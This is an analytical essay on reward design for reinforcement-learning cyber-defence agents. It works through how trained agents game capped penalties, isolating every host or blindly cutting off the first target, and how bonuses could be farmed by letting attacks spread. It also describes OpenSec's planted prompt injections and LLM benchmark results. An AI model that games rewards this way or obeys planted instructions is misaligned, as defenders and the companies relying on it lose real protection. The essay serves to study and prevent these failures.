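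Mass isolation removes the attacker's influence on the score. In the example, an agent that isolates everything under the cap scores −10.5 in every episode, whichever host the attacker starts from. The careful agent, whose policy is better by the designer's real criteria, scores −6 in some episodes and −46 in others, with a standard deviation of 16.

The signal fades gradually toward zero as the attempts become more alike. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. If the agent isolates everything in 99% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight will contain only such attempts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a policy as "effectively frozen" when 85% of its groups gave no signal, although the cause there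 was too many failed attempts, not a successful exploit.

The remaining 8% of groups could still move the agent away from mass isolation, depending on how the odd attempt scores. In a group of eight with seven identical returns, the odd one has an advantage of about +2.65 if it is higher and −2.65 if it is lower, whatever the size of the gap. A beginner that isolates a random host will beat mass isolation's −10.5 only one time in ten, so these groups mostly push the agent back towards mass isolation. A skilled watcher would beat −10.5 four times in five. GRPO would on average reinforce the watcher even though its mean return is lower, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the rare large loss. But an agent that settled on mass isolation early has had no chance to become a skilled watcher.

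This problem is not specific to GRPO. If all of an agent's episodes scored the same, PPO's second network would soon learn to predict that score exactly, and the advantages would shrink towards zero. Under GRPO the advantages are exactly zero, and the effect is easy to spot from the standard deviation that GRPO already computes.

In mathematics training, where most of the research on this comes from, a standard deviation of zero is routine and not necessarily a warning. He and colleagues found that 28% to 45% of training batches under ordinary GRPO gave no signal, depending on the model. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports the same for 58.77% of the 16,882 steps in one run, with the share rising from 53.6% early on to 61.8% near the end. Answers to maths problems are usually scored as either right or wrong, so ties are common. In one of the models that He and colleagues trained, 15.2% of groups had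 harmless ties, with eight correct answers each.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that call tools, which are closer to a defence agent. In Cybersec OpenEnv, however, a return is the sum of rewards from 70 or 80 turns against an attacker with random timing and one of three styles. An agent that was really defending the network would almost never get the same total every time, so a tie across whole batches was suspicious, unlike a tie on an arithmetic problem. Neither the average return nor, as He and colleagues point out, the usual loss curves would have shown the tie.

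Some methods restore a training signal to groups with equal rewards, but they can make an exploit worse. A method from He and colleagues adds made-up reward values to the group before calculating the average. When all the real attempts have the same positive reward, the made-up values are lower, so every real attempt gets a positive advantage. This is sensible when a positive reward means a correct answer. But if the agent got the same high score in every episode by disconnecting the whole company, the method would train it to do so more reliably.

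Rewarding variety has a different drawback, which is that the agent can learn to vary its actions whether or not that helps the network. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines an accuracy score with a diversity score, so that a group that ties on one can still differ on the other. Lonely Guy likewise added three reward terms to stop the model from repeating a single action. When a group's defence scores are equal, though, the variety terms are the only source of differences, so the agent learns from variety alone. This may lead it to try something better than mass isolation, but as long as the cap stays in place, the defence score will still favour going back to isolating everything.

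### Why designers cap penalties, and what else they could do

Lonely Guy does not explain why the penalty was capped, but there are good reasons for a cap. In a network of 1,000 hosts, an uncapped penalty of 0.1 per host per turn would take 7,000 points from an agent that isolated every host for 70 turns. The 40-point penalty for a successful attack would be tiny by comparison. Such episodes would be common early in training, and a few of them could dominate an update. Under PPO, the value network would also have to predict returns anywhere between 0 and −7,000. A cap also makes scores easier to compare when a developer trains on networks of different sizes.

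Security environments for language models often bound rewards or cap penalties. Inmodel Labs' *code-security-review*, in which an agent looks for bugs in code snippets, declares a reward range of 0 to 1. An environment by Humanlearning has the agent repair access-control flaws in software. Its optional dense training mode caps the penalties for bad behaviour, while evaluation by default uses a sparse score given at the end. The environment also penalises "deny-all" fixes, which remove the flaw by locking everyone out, much as a defence agent might disconnect every host. *OpenSec* (2026), an incident-response environment, caps its penalty for false positives within each category of action.

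A bound on the whole return is harmless if it preserves the trade-off between disruption and security. The problem arises when a designer caps the disruption penalty but leaves the penalty for a successful attack at its full size. In the ten-host example, no policy can lose more than 110 points (70 for isolation and 40 for the attack). Dividing the return by 110 and adding 1 puts every possible score between 0 and 1. The careful policy then scores 0.87, doing nothing scores 0.64 and isolating everything scores 0.36, which is the same order as before. The rescaling that Tholl and colleagues applied to CAGE 2 also preserves the order of policies.

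Rescaling does not help much if one term is still much larger than the others, as in the 1,000-host network. There, the designer can base the penalty on the share of hosts offline. If the agent loses 1 point a turn when the whole network is offline and half a point when half of it is, the penalty never exceeds 1 point a turn, but every isolation adds to it. In a ten-host network, this equals the uncapped penalty of 0.1 per host. In a larger network, each host counts for less. An agent that isolated one of 1,000 hosts for 60 turns would lose only 0.06 points, so the designer would probably have to weight important hosts more heavily.

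A smooth curve that levels off is not a real alternative. Suppose the penalty per turn is

K × (1 − e^(−cn/K))

which rises with every isolated host but never quite reaches *K*. With *K* at 0.15 and *c* at 0.1, the tenth host adds about 0.0002 points a turn, or just over a hundredth of a point in 70 turns. Isolating everything loses almost exactly what it loses under the hard cap.

GRPO reduces the need for a cap because it already divides by the standard deviation. He et al. note that values standardised this way are bounded whatever the original rewards. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed about 2.65 in either direction. However, an extreme return can still shrink the differences between the other advantages. If mass isolation scored −7,000 in the group of six above, the difference in advantage between isolating the right host and the wrong one would fall from 1.57 to about 0.015.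 The agent would learn almost nothing from that group except not to isolate everything. Penalising the share of hosts offline avoids this because it keeps the worst return at −70.

A designer can also limit isolation directly. In the simulator described in the *Blue Team Action Catalogue*, isolating a host uses 5 units of an energy budget and bringing it back uses 3. Each isolation also raises a business downtime score. With 20 units, an agent could isolate at most four hosts, even if the downtime score stopped rising after the first.

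## Does a penalty that grows with each isolated host close the loophole?

Without a cap, every isolated host adds the same amount to the penalty, and isolating everything is no longer worthwhile. In the ten-host example, isolating every host loses 70 points, compared with 14 for watching and then isolating one. The linear penalty also means the agent needs evidence before isolating each host. Taking a host offline for the last 60 turns adds 6 points to the penalty and a successful attack loses 40, so isolation is worthwhile only if it has a better than 15% chance of stopping the attack. That threshold is the same for every host, whereas under the 0.15 cap it falls to zero from the third host on.

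Nyberg and Johnson (2023) used a linear penalty of this kind in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*. Their simulator models a network as a graph of attack steps and the defences that block them. The agent loses 1 point a turn for each defence it has switched on, and takes a larger one-time penalty for each target the attacker captures. They added the penalty for defences because an agent scored only on the targets could shut off the entire system at once. Their trained agents outperformed simple rules, such as switching on a defence whenever an alert appears on a step it protects.

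However, an episode in their simulator ends once the attacker has no step left to work on, and the penalties end with it. If episodes in the ten-host example ended as soon as the attack failed, isolating all ten hosts on the first turn would lose 1 point instead of 70. The careful policy would lose about 9, nearly all of it from the attacks it misses. Nyberg and Johnson's agent can switch on only one defence a turn, but if it isolated the ten hosts one after another until the episode ended, it would still lose only 2.2 points on average, provided the attack needed more than ten turns. A linear penalty therefore rules out mass isolation only if it keeps adding up after the attack has failed. To ensure that it does, the designer can run every episode to its full length, or subtract the penalty for the remaining turns when an episode ends early.

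### The second exploit in Cybersec OpenEnv

Once Lonely Guy had removed the cap, the model found another shortcut. On the first turn, before any alert had appeared, it isolated the first valid target without investigating any target. This single decision blocked the stage of the attack that all the others depended on. The attack ended at once, and the model received the full bonus for a clean finish.

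The attacker's random timing and varying style made no difference because the model acted before either could have an effect. The chain had only one starting point, so the attacker had no other route.

Lonely Guy does not explain why the first valid target was also the start of the chain. The environment may have listed targets in the order of the attack, so that the model could choose correctly without knowing anything about the network. Shuffling the list would have made this shortcut harder, but with only three training scenarios, the model could still have learned the right target for each. It is also unclear whether the episode ended when the attack did. If so, the disruption penalty applied for only one turn and could hardly have deterred the model.

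### The ten-host example with a fixed entry host

Suppose the attacker in the ten-host example always enters through the same host. An agent that isolates this host on the first turn, without looking at anything, stops every attack and loses 7 points. The careful policy stops 80% of attacks and loses 14 points, and it would have to stop more than 97.5% to lose fewer than 7.

Changing the size of the linear penalty does not help. With a penalty of *c* per host per turn, blind isolation loses 70*c* and the careful policy loses 60*c* + 8. The careful policy does better than blind isolation only if *c* is above 0.8, but it does worse than doing nothing once *c* exceeds about 0.53, so no value of *c* makes it the best of the three.

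The designer could instead add a bonus for isolating a host that the agent has confirmed as compromised. The careful agent earns it in 80% of episodes, so the bonus must exceed 8.75 points to make up the 7-point difference. The designer could also keep the reward unchanged and go back to choosing the entry host at random. Isolating one host blindly would then lose 43 points on average.

| Policy | Loss with fixed entry | Loss with fixed entry and a bonus of 10 | Loss with random entry |
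|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the usual entry host on turn 1 | 7 | 7 | 43 |
| Watch, then isolate one host | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Isolate everything | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both changes put the careful policy first among these four, but the bonus also rewards a fifth policy. If the attacker is on the entry host from the start, an agent can investigate that host on turn 1, confirm the compromise and isolate it on turn 2. It loses 6.9 points for the isolation and earns the 10-point bonus, a net gain of 3.1 points. This is better than isolating a host with no evidence, but the agent still has no use for the alerts because it knows in advance where to look.

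Choosing the entry host at random removes that knowledge. With two equally likely entry hosts, isolating both on the first turn loses 14 points, the same as the careful policy. With three, isolating all of them loses 21, and the careful policy is clearly better. But a little randomness is not enough, because if one host is the entry point more than 82.5% of the time, isolating it blindly still does best.

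The flaw in Cybersec OpenEnv was therefore in the scenario as much as in the penalty. Every attack started from the same server, and the model learned to disconnect it. A security team would be right to do the same if it knew where every attack would start, but real defenders do not know this.

The designers of CAGE 2 faced a similar risk. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the B-line attacker selects its hosts from a predefined list. The attacker also starts on a predetermined office computer that the agent cannot restore, and *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this rule to a wish to "prevent trivial defence strategies". The *isolate* action that Tholl and colleagues added may make such a strategy possible again.

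Other researchers have varied the scenario. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) includes one test in which the attacker is B-line or Meander with equal probability, and another that randomises the layout of the office and enterprise subnets at the start of each evaluation episode. Such tests can expose an agent that has memorised a route, but the designer has to vary the training episodes too to prevent this. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for early debugging, but recommend that environments also support attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt to the defence.

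### The developer's repair

Lonely Guy changed the reward. The model now earned 1.5 points for containing a target if it had already investigated the target and confirmed that it was compromised. Three terms discouraged repetition by rewarding varied actions and attention to the observations.

The developer also changed the training procedure. In a warm-up round, the model learned the answer format and the basics of the task from 1,500 rows of example data produced by a scripted policy. It then generated its own episodes at a temperature of 1.4, which makes unlikely choices more common, and learned from the results. Lonely Guy calls this self-play, a term that usually means training a model against copies of itself, but the attacker here was still a script.

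The warm-up may have mattered more than it appears to. In the ten-host example with random entry, an untrained agent that watches and then guesses does slightly worse than one that does nothing. Until its guesses are right more than 15% of the time, training will push it towards doing nothing. Examples from a scripted policy can raise a model's accuracy above that threshold before reinforcement learning begins.

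After 120 training steps, 98.3% of the model's actions were valid, up from about 59% at the start of the second round. The average returns were as follows.

| Scenario | Scripted policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 2.87 | 5.52 |
| Identity takeover | 2.99 | 1.14 |
| Insider | 3.06 | 5.31 |
| Cloud metadata (test only) | 3.05 | 5.48 |

The same language model scored 4.91 without training on the test scenario, which Lonely Guy ran for 30 episodes. The untrained model therefore already had about three-quarters of the trained model's lead over the script. Lonely Guy describes the trained and untrained models as roughly level overall on the three training scenarios. It is odd for training to help on an unfamiliar attack but not on the ones the model practised, and chance could explain the 0.57-point gain on the test scenario. Returns in the identity scenario had a standard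 deviation of 2.58. If returns in the test scenario varied as much, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.67, which is larger than the gain.

The fall in the identity scenario is harder to dismiss. The model finished 1.85 points below the script, and the standard error of its average is about 0.47 if that average also comes from 30 episodes. Lonely Guy says that repeated login requests are ambiguous evidence and that the model was still exploring after a short training run. The model may instead have learned a routine for isolating servers, which works less well when the attack begins with a person's account.

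### What the returns leave out

Lonely Guy concludes that the model learned to wait for a signal, investigate, confirm and only then contain. The returns cannot establish this because they combine disruption, the outcome of the attack and penalties for invalid answers, and the published results do not include the number of isolations, their duration or how many were false positives. Part of any gain could come from better formatting. If the evaluation included the 1.5-point bonus, earning it one extra time in 38% of episodes would account for the whole gain over the untrained model.

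The test scenario does not rule out the old shortcut either. The rule "isolate the first valid target" can transfer to any new attack built as a chain, provided the chain again starts at the first target. Lonely Guy writes that blind isolation on the first turn now "earns nothing", but does not mention removing the bonus for a clean finish. If that bonus remained, blind isolation would forgo 1.5 points but could still end the attack.

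An audit of a larger benchmark shows how a total return can hide what produced it. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined the fourth CAGE challenge, in which a team of agents defends an enterprise network. Two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, averaged −187.32 and −136.43 in their tests. The 1-point penalty for ordering a restore accounted for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them, so most of the gap reflected how many restores each defender ordered.

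The simulator also discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous action, but it still subtracts the point for a discarded restore. H-MARL normally checks whether an agent is busy to avoid sending such orders. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, its average return fell by 145.98 points, although every action carried out on the network was identical. They also tested a simple rule whose restores were correct 65.2% of the time by KEEP's own criterion, compared with 45.6% for KEEP. The rule also recovered more hosts, but it scored 332.97 points lower, almost entirely because of restore penalties.

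These results show that a better-targeted defender can have a much worse return. Rice and colleagues could see this because they recorded the actions the simulator carried out and, for some of the tests, which hosts the attacker actually controlled. The results concern restores in a different environment, so they do not show that Lonely Guy's model lacks restraint. A similar record from Cybersec OpenEnv would show whether the model investigates before it isolates.

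### Can an agent farm the bonuses?

A bonus for confirmed containment can create an exploit of its own. In the ten-host example, the bonus has to exceed 8.75 points for the careful policy to score higher than blind isolation, but keeping one host offline for the entire episode loses at most 7 points. Any bonus that large therefore makes each confirmed isolation a net gain, so an agent can increase its reward by letting the attacker compromise more hosts.

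Suppose the bonus is 10 points. An agent that isolates the first compromised host after 10 turns earns 10 points and loses 6, for a net gain of 4. Another agent waits until turn 30, after the attacker has reached a second host, then confirms and isolates both. It earns 20 points and loses 8, for a net gain of 12. Waiting is the better policy unless it raises the chance of a successful attack by more than 20 percentage points.

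The 1.5-point bonus in Cybersec OpenEnv could have this effect, depending on the penalty per isolated asset, which Lonely Guy does not give. The model has no action for reconnecting an asset, so it cannot isolate and release the same one repeatedly. If the environment counts each action as a new containment, the model might still collect the bonus several times by isolating a target, patching it and then blocking its outgoing traffic. Limiting the bonus to one per target would prevent that, and limiting it to one per episode would also remove the reason to let the attack spread.

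A designer can also penalise the attacker's progress. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that adds points for containing the attacker or blocking its spread and subtracts them for each step the attacker completes, with larger penalties for later stages. An agent that lets the attacker advance then loses points before it can earn the next bonus. This works only if the penalties for the extra steps and the added disruption together exceed the bonus those steps make available.

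The reward terms for varied actions are easier to exploit, because a model can alternate between investigating and patching even when it has no reason to do either. Wasting turns this way gives the attacker more time, which limits the exploit somewhat, but not in episodes where the attack is already over.

### Penalties that grow faster than linearly

Since a capped penalty is too lenient on mass isolation, a designer might choose one that grows faster than linearly, so that each additional isolated host adds more to the penalty than the last. This can be reasonable because a company may barely notice losing one of its three mail servers but has no email if it loses all three.

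*ASCEND* (2026), which is about designing networks for homes rather than cyber defence, uses such a penalty to compare designs. An outage that cuts off about 73,000 homes has a penalty of 1.00, and one that cuts off 146,000 has a penalty of 3.02. The designers chose this because they particularly wanted to avoid large outages, and a linear penalty would treat two outages of 10,000 homes each as equal to a single outage of 20,000.

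In a defence agent's reward, the same idea can make large attacks not worth stopping. Suppose the penalty per turn is 0.1 times the square of the number of isolated hosts, which equals the linear penalty when one host is isolated. The table shows the total penalty for stopping attacks when the agent can do so only by keeping several hosts offline for 60 turns. The agent loses 40 points if it lets any of these attacks succeed.

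| Hosts the agent must isolate | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 18 | 54 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 7 | 42 | 294 |

With five hosts to isolate, the linear penalty totals 30 points and the agent contains the attack. The squared penalty totals 150, so the agent lets the attack run. It would also ignore any other attack that requires isolating three or more hosts, so it acts only against small intrusions and leaves the serious ones alone. The linear penalty has the same effect, but only from seven hosts.

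Nyberg and Johnson set the penalty for a captured target at 1.5 times the total time needed to complete every attack step. The agent therefore loses less reward by keeping one defence on throughout the longest possible attack than by losing one target, but more by keeping two on. If it needed both for that long to save a single target, it would earn more reward by giving up the target.

Under a squared penalty, each mistaken isolation also raises the penalty for the next one. Suppose the agent has wrongly isolated two hosts and cannot reconnect them. Isolating a third for the remaining 60 turns adds 30 points to the penalty, compared with 6 under the linear penalty, so the agent needs to be 75% sure that this will stop the attack, rather than 15%. After a few false positives early in an episode, the best policy may be to do nothing, even when later alerts point to the right host.

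Raising the penalty for a successful attack to 160 points would make the five-host containment worthwhile again. But it would also make the agent much quicker to isolate a single host. With no other hosts offline, it would do so at a suspicion of 3.75%, a quarter of the previous threshold. Another response to inaction is to reduce the penalty for the defensive action. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the researchers asked a language model for rewards that would make the defence agent more proactive, and one version had a much smaller penalty for placing a decoy than the original. Reducing the isolation penalty in the same way would weaken the protection that the steep penalty was meant to provide.

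The underlying problem is that the steep curve applies only to hosts the agent takes offline, while the penalty for a successful attack stays flat. *ASCEND* bases its penalty on the number of homes an outage isolates. A designer could similarly apply one curve to every unavailable host, whether the agent isolated it or the attacker disabled it. If an attack would disable the same five hosts for the same 60 turns, letting it run would then lose the same 150 points as isolating them, plus the 40 for the attack's success. This would not help against an attacker that steals data and leaves every host running. For those attacks, the designer still has to decide how many hours of lost work are as bad as a stolen database.

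## What happens when only wrong containment is penalised, up to a limit?

The disruption penalties in the earlier examples apply to every host the agent takes offline, including the one the attacker is using. A designer can instead penalise only false positives, so that cutting off a host the attacker controls carries no penalty. This is easy to do in a simulator, which records which targets belong to the attack.

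*OpenSec*, by Jarrod Barnes of Arc Intelligence, describes an environment that penalises only wrong containment and caps the penalty. Barnes built it to measure whether language models responding to security incidents can hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

### The environment and its reward

The defence agent has 15 turns. It can search logs, open alerts and read emails. It can also isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. The attacker follows a fixed sequence: it sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, but it can choose only among the moves the scenario allows at each stage.

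Every scenario also contains planted instructions, known as *prompt injections*. An email might include a fake security notice with instructions to block a harmless domain. An attacker who fools the defence agent with such a notice can get it to shut down the company's own services. The agent can't protect itself by refusing to read suspicious material, because it also needs that material as evidence. Labels mark each item as untrusted, corroborated or verified.

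The reward has four parts.

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Attribution | +1 for each detail of the attack correctly identified, −0.5 for each left unknown |
| Containment | +1 for each correct action, −0.5 for each false positive up to a cap |
| Planted instructions | −2 each time the agent acts on planted text it has read |
| Time | −0.1 per turn |

The project's leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), gives the cap as 1 point per action type. Two wrong isolations in an episode therefore reach the cap for isolating hosts, and a third adds no further penalty. With three types of containment, an agent can lose at most 3 points for false positives.

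Only actions the agent carries out affect the containment score, so a report that recommends isolating a host earns no containment points. If the agent fails to contain a target that is part of the attack, it misses the 1-point bonus but receives no penalty.

### When does a guess pay?

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected target really belongs to the attack. Containing it earns 1 point if the suspicion is right, loses 0.5 if it is wrong, and uses a turn either way. The expected gain is

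p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6

which is positive when *p* exceeds 0.4. If the agent would have used the turn anyway, the 0.1 drops out and the break-even probability is one third.

After two false positives of the same type, another mistake adds no penalty, and the expected gain from containment becomes *p* − 0.1. Containment is then worthwhile if the agent's suspicion is above 10%. If the agent would have used the turn anyway, any suspicion is enough.

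*OpenSec* justifies the penalty on the grounds that, if mistakes were only lightly penalised, the best policy would "spray containment actions indiscriminately". However, because the penalty is limited, the third and later mistakes of each type add little or no further penalty.

The cap also affects whether the agent uses the turn to look for more evidence. Suppose the agent suspects two domains and has no reason to prefer either, but exactly one belongs to the attacker. A log search takes one turn and points to the right domain 90% of the time. The table shows the expected gain from each policy before any wrong blocks and after two.

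| Policy | No wrong blocks so far | Two wrong blocks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Block one domain at random | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Block both | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Search the logs, then block one | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At the start of the episode, searching is more than twice as good as blocking both domains, but after two mistakes, blocking both is better. The agent therefore loses its incentive to investigate when its mistakes give it reason to trust its suspicions less.

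The penalty for acting on planted instructions partly counteracts this because it has no cap. If there is a 10% chance that a suspected domain appears only in planted text, blocking it loses an extra 0.2 points on average. That raises the break-even probability from 40% to about 53% before the cap and from 10% to 30% after it. However, the penalty protects only targets that the planted text names, and not, for example, a payroll server that the attacker never mentions.

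The cap limits the penalty for further mistakes, but containing everything from the start is still not always worthwhile. In the ten-host example, the defender lost 40 points for a successful attack, whereas finding a target in OpenSec earns only 1 point. Suppose a scenario has five hosts and the attacker controls one. Isolating all five earns 1 point but loses 1 for false positives and 0.5 for the turns, for a total of −0.5. Leaving them all online would score 0. If the attacker controls two of the five, isolating all of them scores +0.5.

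*OpenSec* warns that a model can "achieve high rewards despite operational failure" by exhausting the available actions. By this calculation, containment alone would produce a high score only if several targets of each type were part of the attack. Otherwise, most of the points would have to come from attribution.

### How language models behaved

Barnes first tested four language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each on the same 40 scenarios. Barnes had not trained any of them on OpenSec's reward, so the cap cannot explain how often they took containment actions. Each model's instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act.

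The table includes two measures that Barnes introduced. The *evidence-gated action rate* is the share of containment actions taken after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the action's target. *Time to first containment* is the turn on which the agent first contained anything.

| Model | Average return | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false positive | Evidence-gated action rate | Time to first containment |
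|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The false-positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, not the share of containments that were wrong. GPT-5.2's rate was 82.5%, because it made at least one wrong containment in 33 of its 40 episodes. *OpenSec* also reports the ratio of wrong to correct containments, which was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four models, so about 30% of their containments were wrong.

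This helps explain why the returns look respectable. Even before the cap applies, an action with a 70% chance of being right gains 0.45 points on average, so the models were right to act by the standard of the reward. But a company would probably not accept a defence agent that took down a legitimate service in most incidents.

The ranking by return is also misleading. Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with false positives and the lowest return, while GPT-5.2 had the most such episodes and the second-highest return. The two models with the highest returns were the two that contained something most often.

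Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. Barnes reports that it investigated for 11 to 15 turns in each and then submitted a report, and that the attacker reached the final stage, sending data out, every time. These episodes were failures of defence, but they improve the model's false-positive rate because they include no wrong containment.

Sonnet 4.5 contained something in 25 episodes, and 18 of those (72%) included a false positive. The equivalent rate was 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and about 70% for DeepSeek. With so few episodes, the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 was much less likely to act than GPT-5.2, but these results don't establish that it chose its targets better when it did.

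A low rate of one kind of error can reflect reluctance to change course rather than good judgement, as a later experiment also illustrates. In *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, Barnes (2026) gave six smaller models valid and invalid criticism of their answers. Gemma 4 26B-A4B abandoned correct answers after invalid criticism 9.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, but it also had the lowest rate of correcting wrong answers after valid criticism, at 63.7%.

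### More models, and what checking achieves

By 9 February 2026 the leaderboard included Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Barnes had added Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex by 19 February, and was still reporting results for eight models in late April. The last column below gives the share of episodes with a false positive, counting only episodes in which the model contained something.

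| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false positive | Evidence-gated action rate | Time to first containment | False positive, if it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.3 | 61.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 10.6 | 85.7% |

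Kimi K2.5 ties with Sonnet 4.5 for the lowest false-positive rate, but it acted in barely half of its episodes and made a mistake in most of those. GPT-5.2 Codex acted in nearly all its episodes and was the least likely of the eight models to make a mistake when it acted.

The leaderboard ranks models by their evidence-gated action rate, on the principle that an agent should check a target before containing it. This is reasonable, since an agent that isolates the right host without checking it was lucky or relied on an assumption that may fail next time. But the two models with the highest rates, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, also had the most episodes with false positives. An agent can find a host in a log, learn nothing that incriminates it and isolate it anyway.

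Waiting longer doesn't guarantee that an agent checks its targets, either. Sonnet 4.5 waited more than six turns longer than GPT-5.2 before its first containment, yet its evidence-gated action rate was less than two percentage points higher.

Barnes thinks the models rely on habits from their training text. In every scenario, all eight began by searching the logs, then fetched an alert and an email. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine attackers usually move to next, and blocked harmless domains such as billing and personnel sites. Isolating that machine is not obviously a mistake, since a human responder might do it as a precaution, but OpenSec counts it as a false positive unless the machine is on the scenario's list of correct targets.

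The test settings probably also affected the scores. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* notes that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran without separate reasoning before their answers, while Kimi K2.5 reasoned by default. Barnes also found that models were less likely to contain anything in early versions of the scenarios, which lacked realistic information about where evidence came from. The exact rates may therefore reflect this set-up as much as the models. Even so, all eight models made at least one wrong containment in 45% or more of their episodes.

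### Training a model on the capped reward

To see what behaviour the reward produces, Barnes trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, using GDPO. This relative of GRPO normalises each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together, which prevents a part with widely varying scores from dominating the total.

| Measure | Trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Containment rate | 75% |
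| False-positive rate | 70% |
| Correct containment | 47.5% |
| Injection violation rate | 37.5% |
| Report submitted | 25% |

If all these figures count episodes, about 93% of the episodes in which the model acted included a false positive. In at least 27.5% of all episodes, the model contained only wrong targets. *OpenSec* presents the run as preliminary and concludes that training directly on this reward is not enough.

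According to Barnes, the model learned to act more often, accept the capped penalties and collect the bonuses for containment and attribution. The break-even arithmetic makes this plausible, but the cap matters only when the model makes at least three mistakes of the same type in one episode. The false-positive rate doesn't measure how often that happened, because it counts an episode with one mistake the same as an episode with ten. If the model rarely made a third mistake, it would have lost almost the same number of points without the cap.

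The drop in reports is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the agent earns attribution points through its report, as seems likely, the model missed those points in three-quarters of its episodes. It looks more like training partly broke the model than taught it an efficient way to score.

It isn't clear whether training made the model contain more often. *OpenSec* compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5, which acted in 62.5% of episodes, but gives no results for Qwen3-4B before training. Featherless' *OpenSec GDPO 4B* (2026), a hosting company's summary of a model that Barnes released, gives the baseline model's containment rate as 97.5%. If that baseline is the untrained Qwen3-4B and Barnes tested it on similar scenarios, the training run in *OpenSec* made the model act less often.

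As with Cybersec OpenEnv, no published experiment on OpenSec varies only the cap. Such an experiment should count the wrong containments of each type in each episode. If the cap is responsible, two runs that differ only in the cap should show different results mainly in episodes with three or more wrong containments of one type.

### Should the agent lose points for missing a target?

Barnes left missed containment unpenalised on purpose, to teach a model to choose correct actions first and to aim for completeness later. Barnes also argues that penalising missed targets wouldn't stop a model that contains everything, because that model would contain the right target along with all the others.

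The second argument is correct, but *OpenSec* partly contradicts it. The paper attributes the high scores available to such a model to both the cap and the lack of a penalty for missed containment, but only the cap can be responsible. The table again uses the scenario with five hosts, one of which the attacker controls.

| Policy | No penalty for a miss | 1-point penalty for a miss |
|---|---|---|
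| Isolate nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Isolate all five, with the cap | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Isolate all five, without the cap | −1.5 | −1.5 |

An agent that isolates everything misses nothing, so the new penalty doesn't change its score. The penalty does lower the score for doing nothing, enough that isolating all five hosts scores higher when the cap applies. Doing nothing still scores higher without the cap.

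If the number of correct targets in a scenario is fixed, subtracting *m* points for each missed target ranks policies in the same order as raising the bonus for each correct containment from 1 to 1 + *m*. When *m* is 1, a guess breaks even at a 24% chance of being correct, down from 40%. Once the agent has reached the cap on penalties for wrong containment, the break-even chance drops from 10% to 5%. Leaving out the penalty for missed targets therefore reduces the pressure to over-contain.

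Under the existing bonus, an agent that finds two targets earns a point more than an agent that finds one. A model that has learned restraint would therefore still have an incentive to find the remaining targets without such a penalty, though Barnes also worries that it would not. The reward gives little incentive to find targets quickly, because apart from the 0.1 points per turn, a correct containment earns the same whether it comes before or after the attacker reaches the data. This matters for an agent like Sonnet 4.5, which on average first acted about 70% of the way through the episode.

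### Staged penalties and rewards for evidence

Barnes proposes adding a penalty for missed containment later in training, once the model reliably picks the right targets. The environment's 160 training scenarios are labelled by difficulty, so a developer could also move the model from easy cases to hard ones. In the five-host scenario, however, a 1-point penalty for a miss makes isolating every host score better than doing nothing as long as the penalty for wrong containment is capped. A developer who follows this plan should remove the cap before adding the new penalty, or the model may unlearn the restraint it learned earlier.

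Removing the cap would keep the break-even probability at 40% for every containment, instead of letting it fall to 10% after two mistakes. However, 40% is still a low standard of proof for disconnecting a server.

Barnes's other main proposal is to make evidence part of the reward. The agent would earn a bonus for containing a target after fetching trusted evidence about it, and incur a penalty for containing one without such evidence. The two halves have different effects. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 points and the agent receives it whether or not the target turns out to be correct. Once the agent has fetched the evidence, the expected gain from containing the target is

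1.5p − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5p − 0.1

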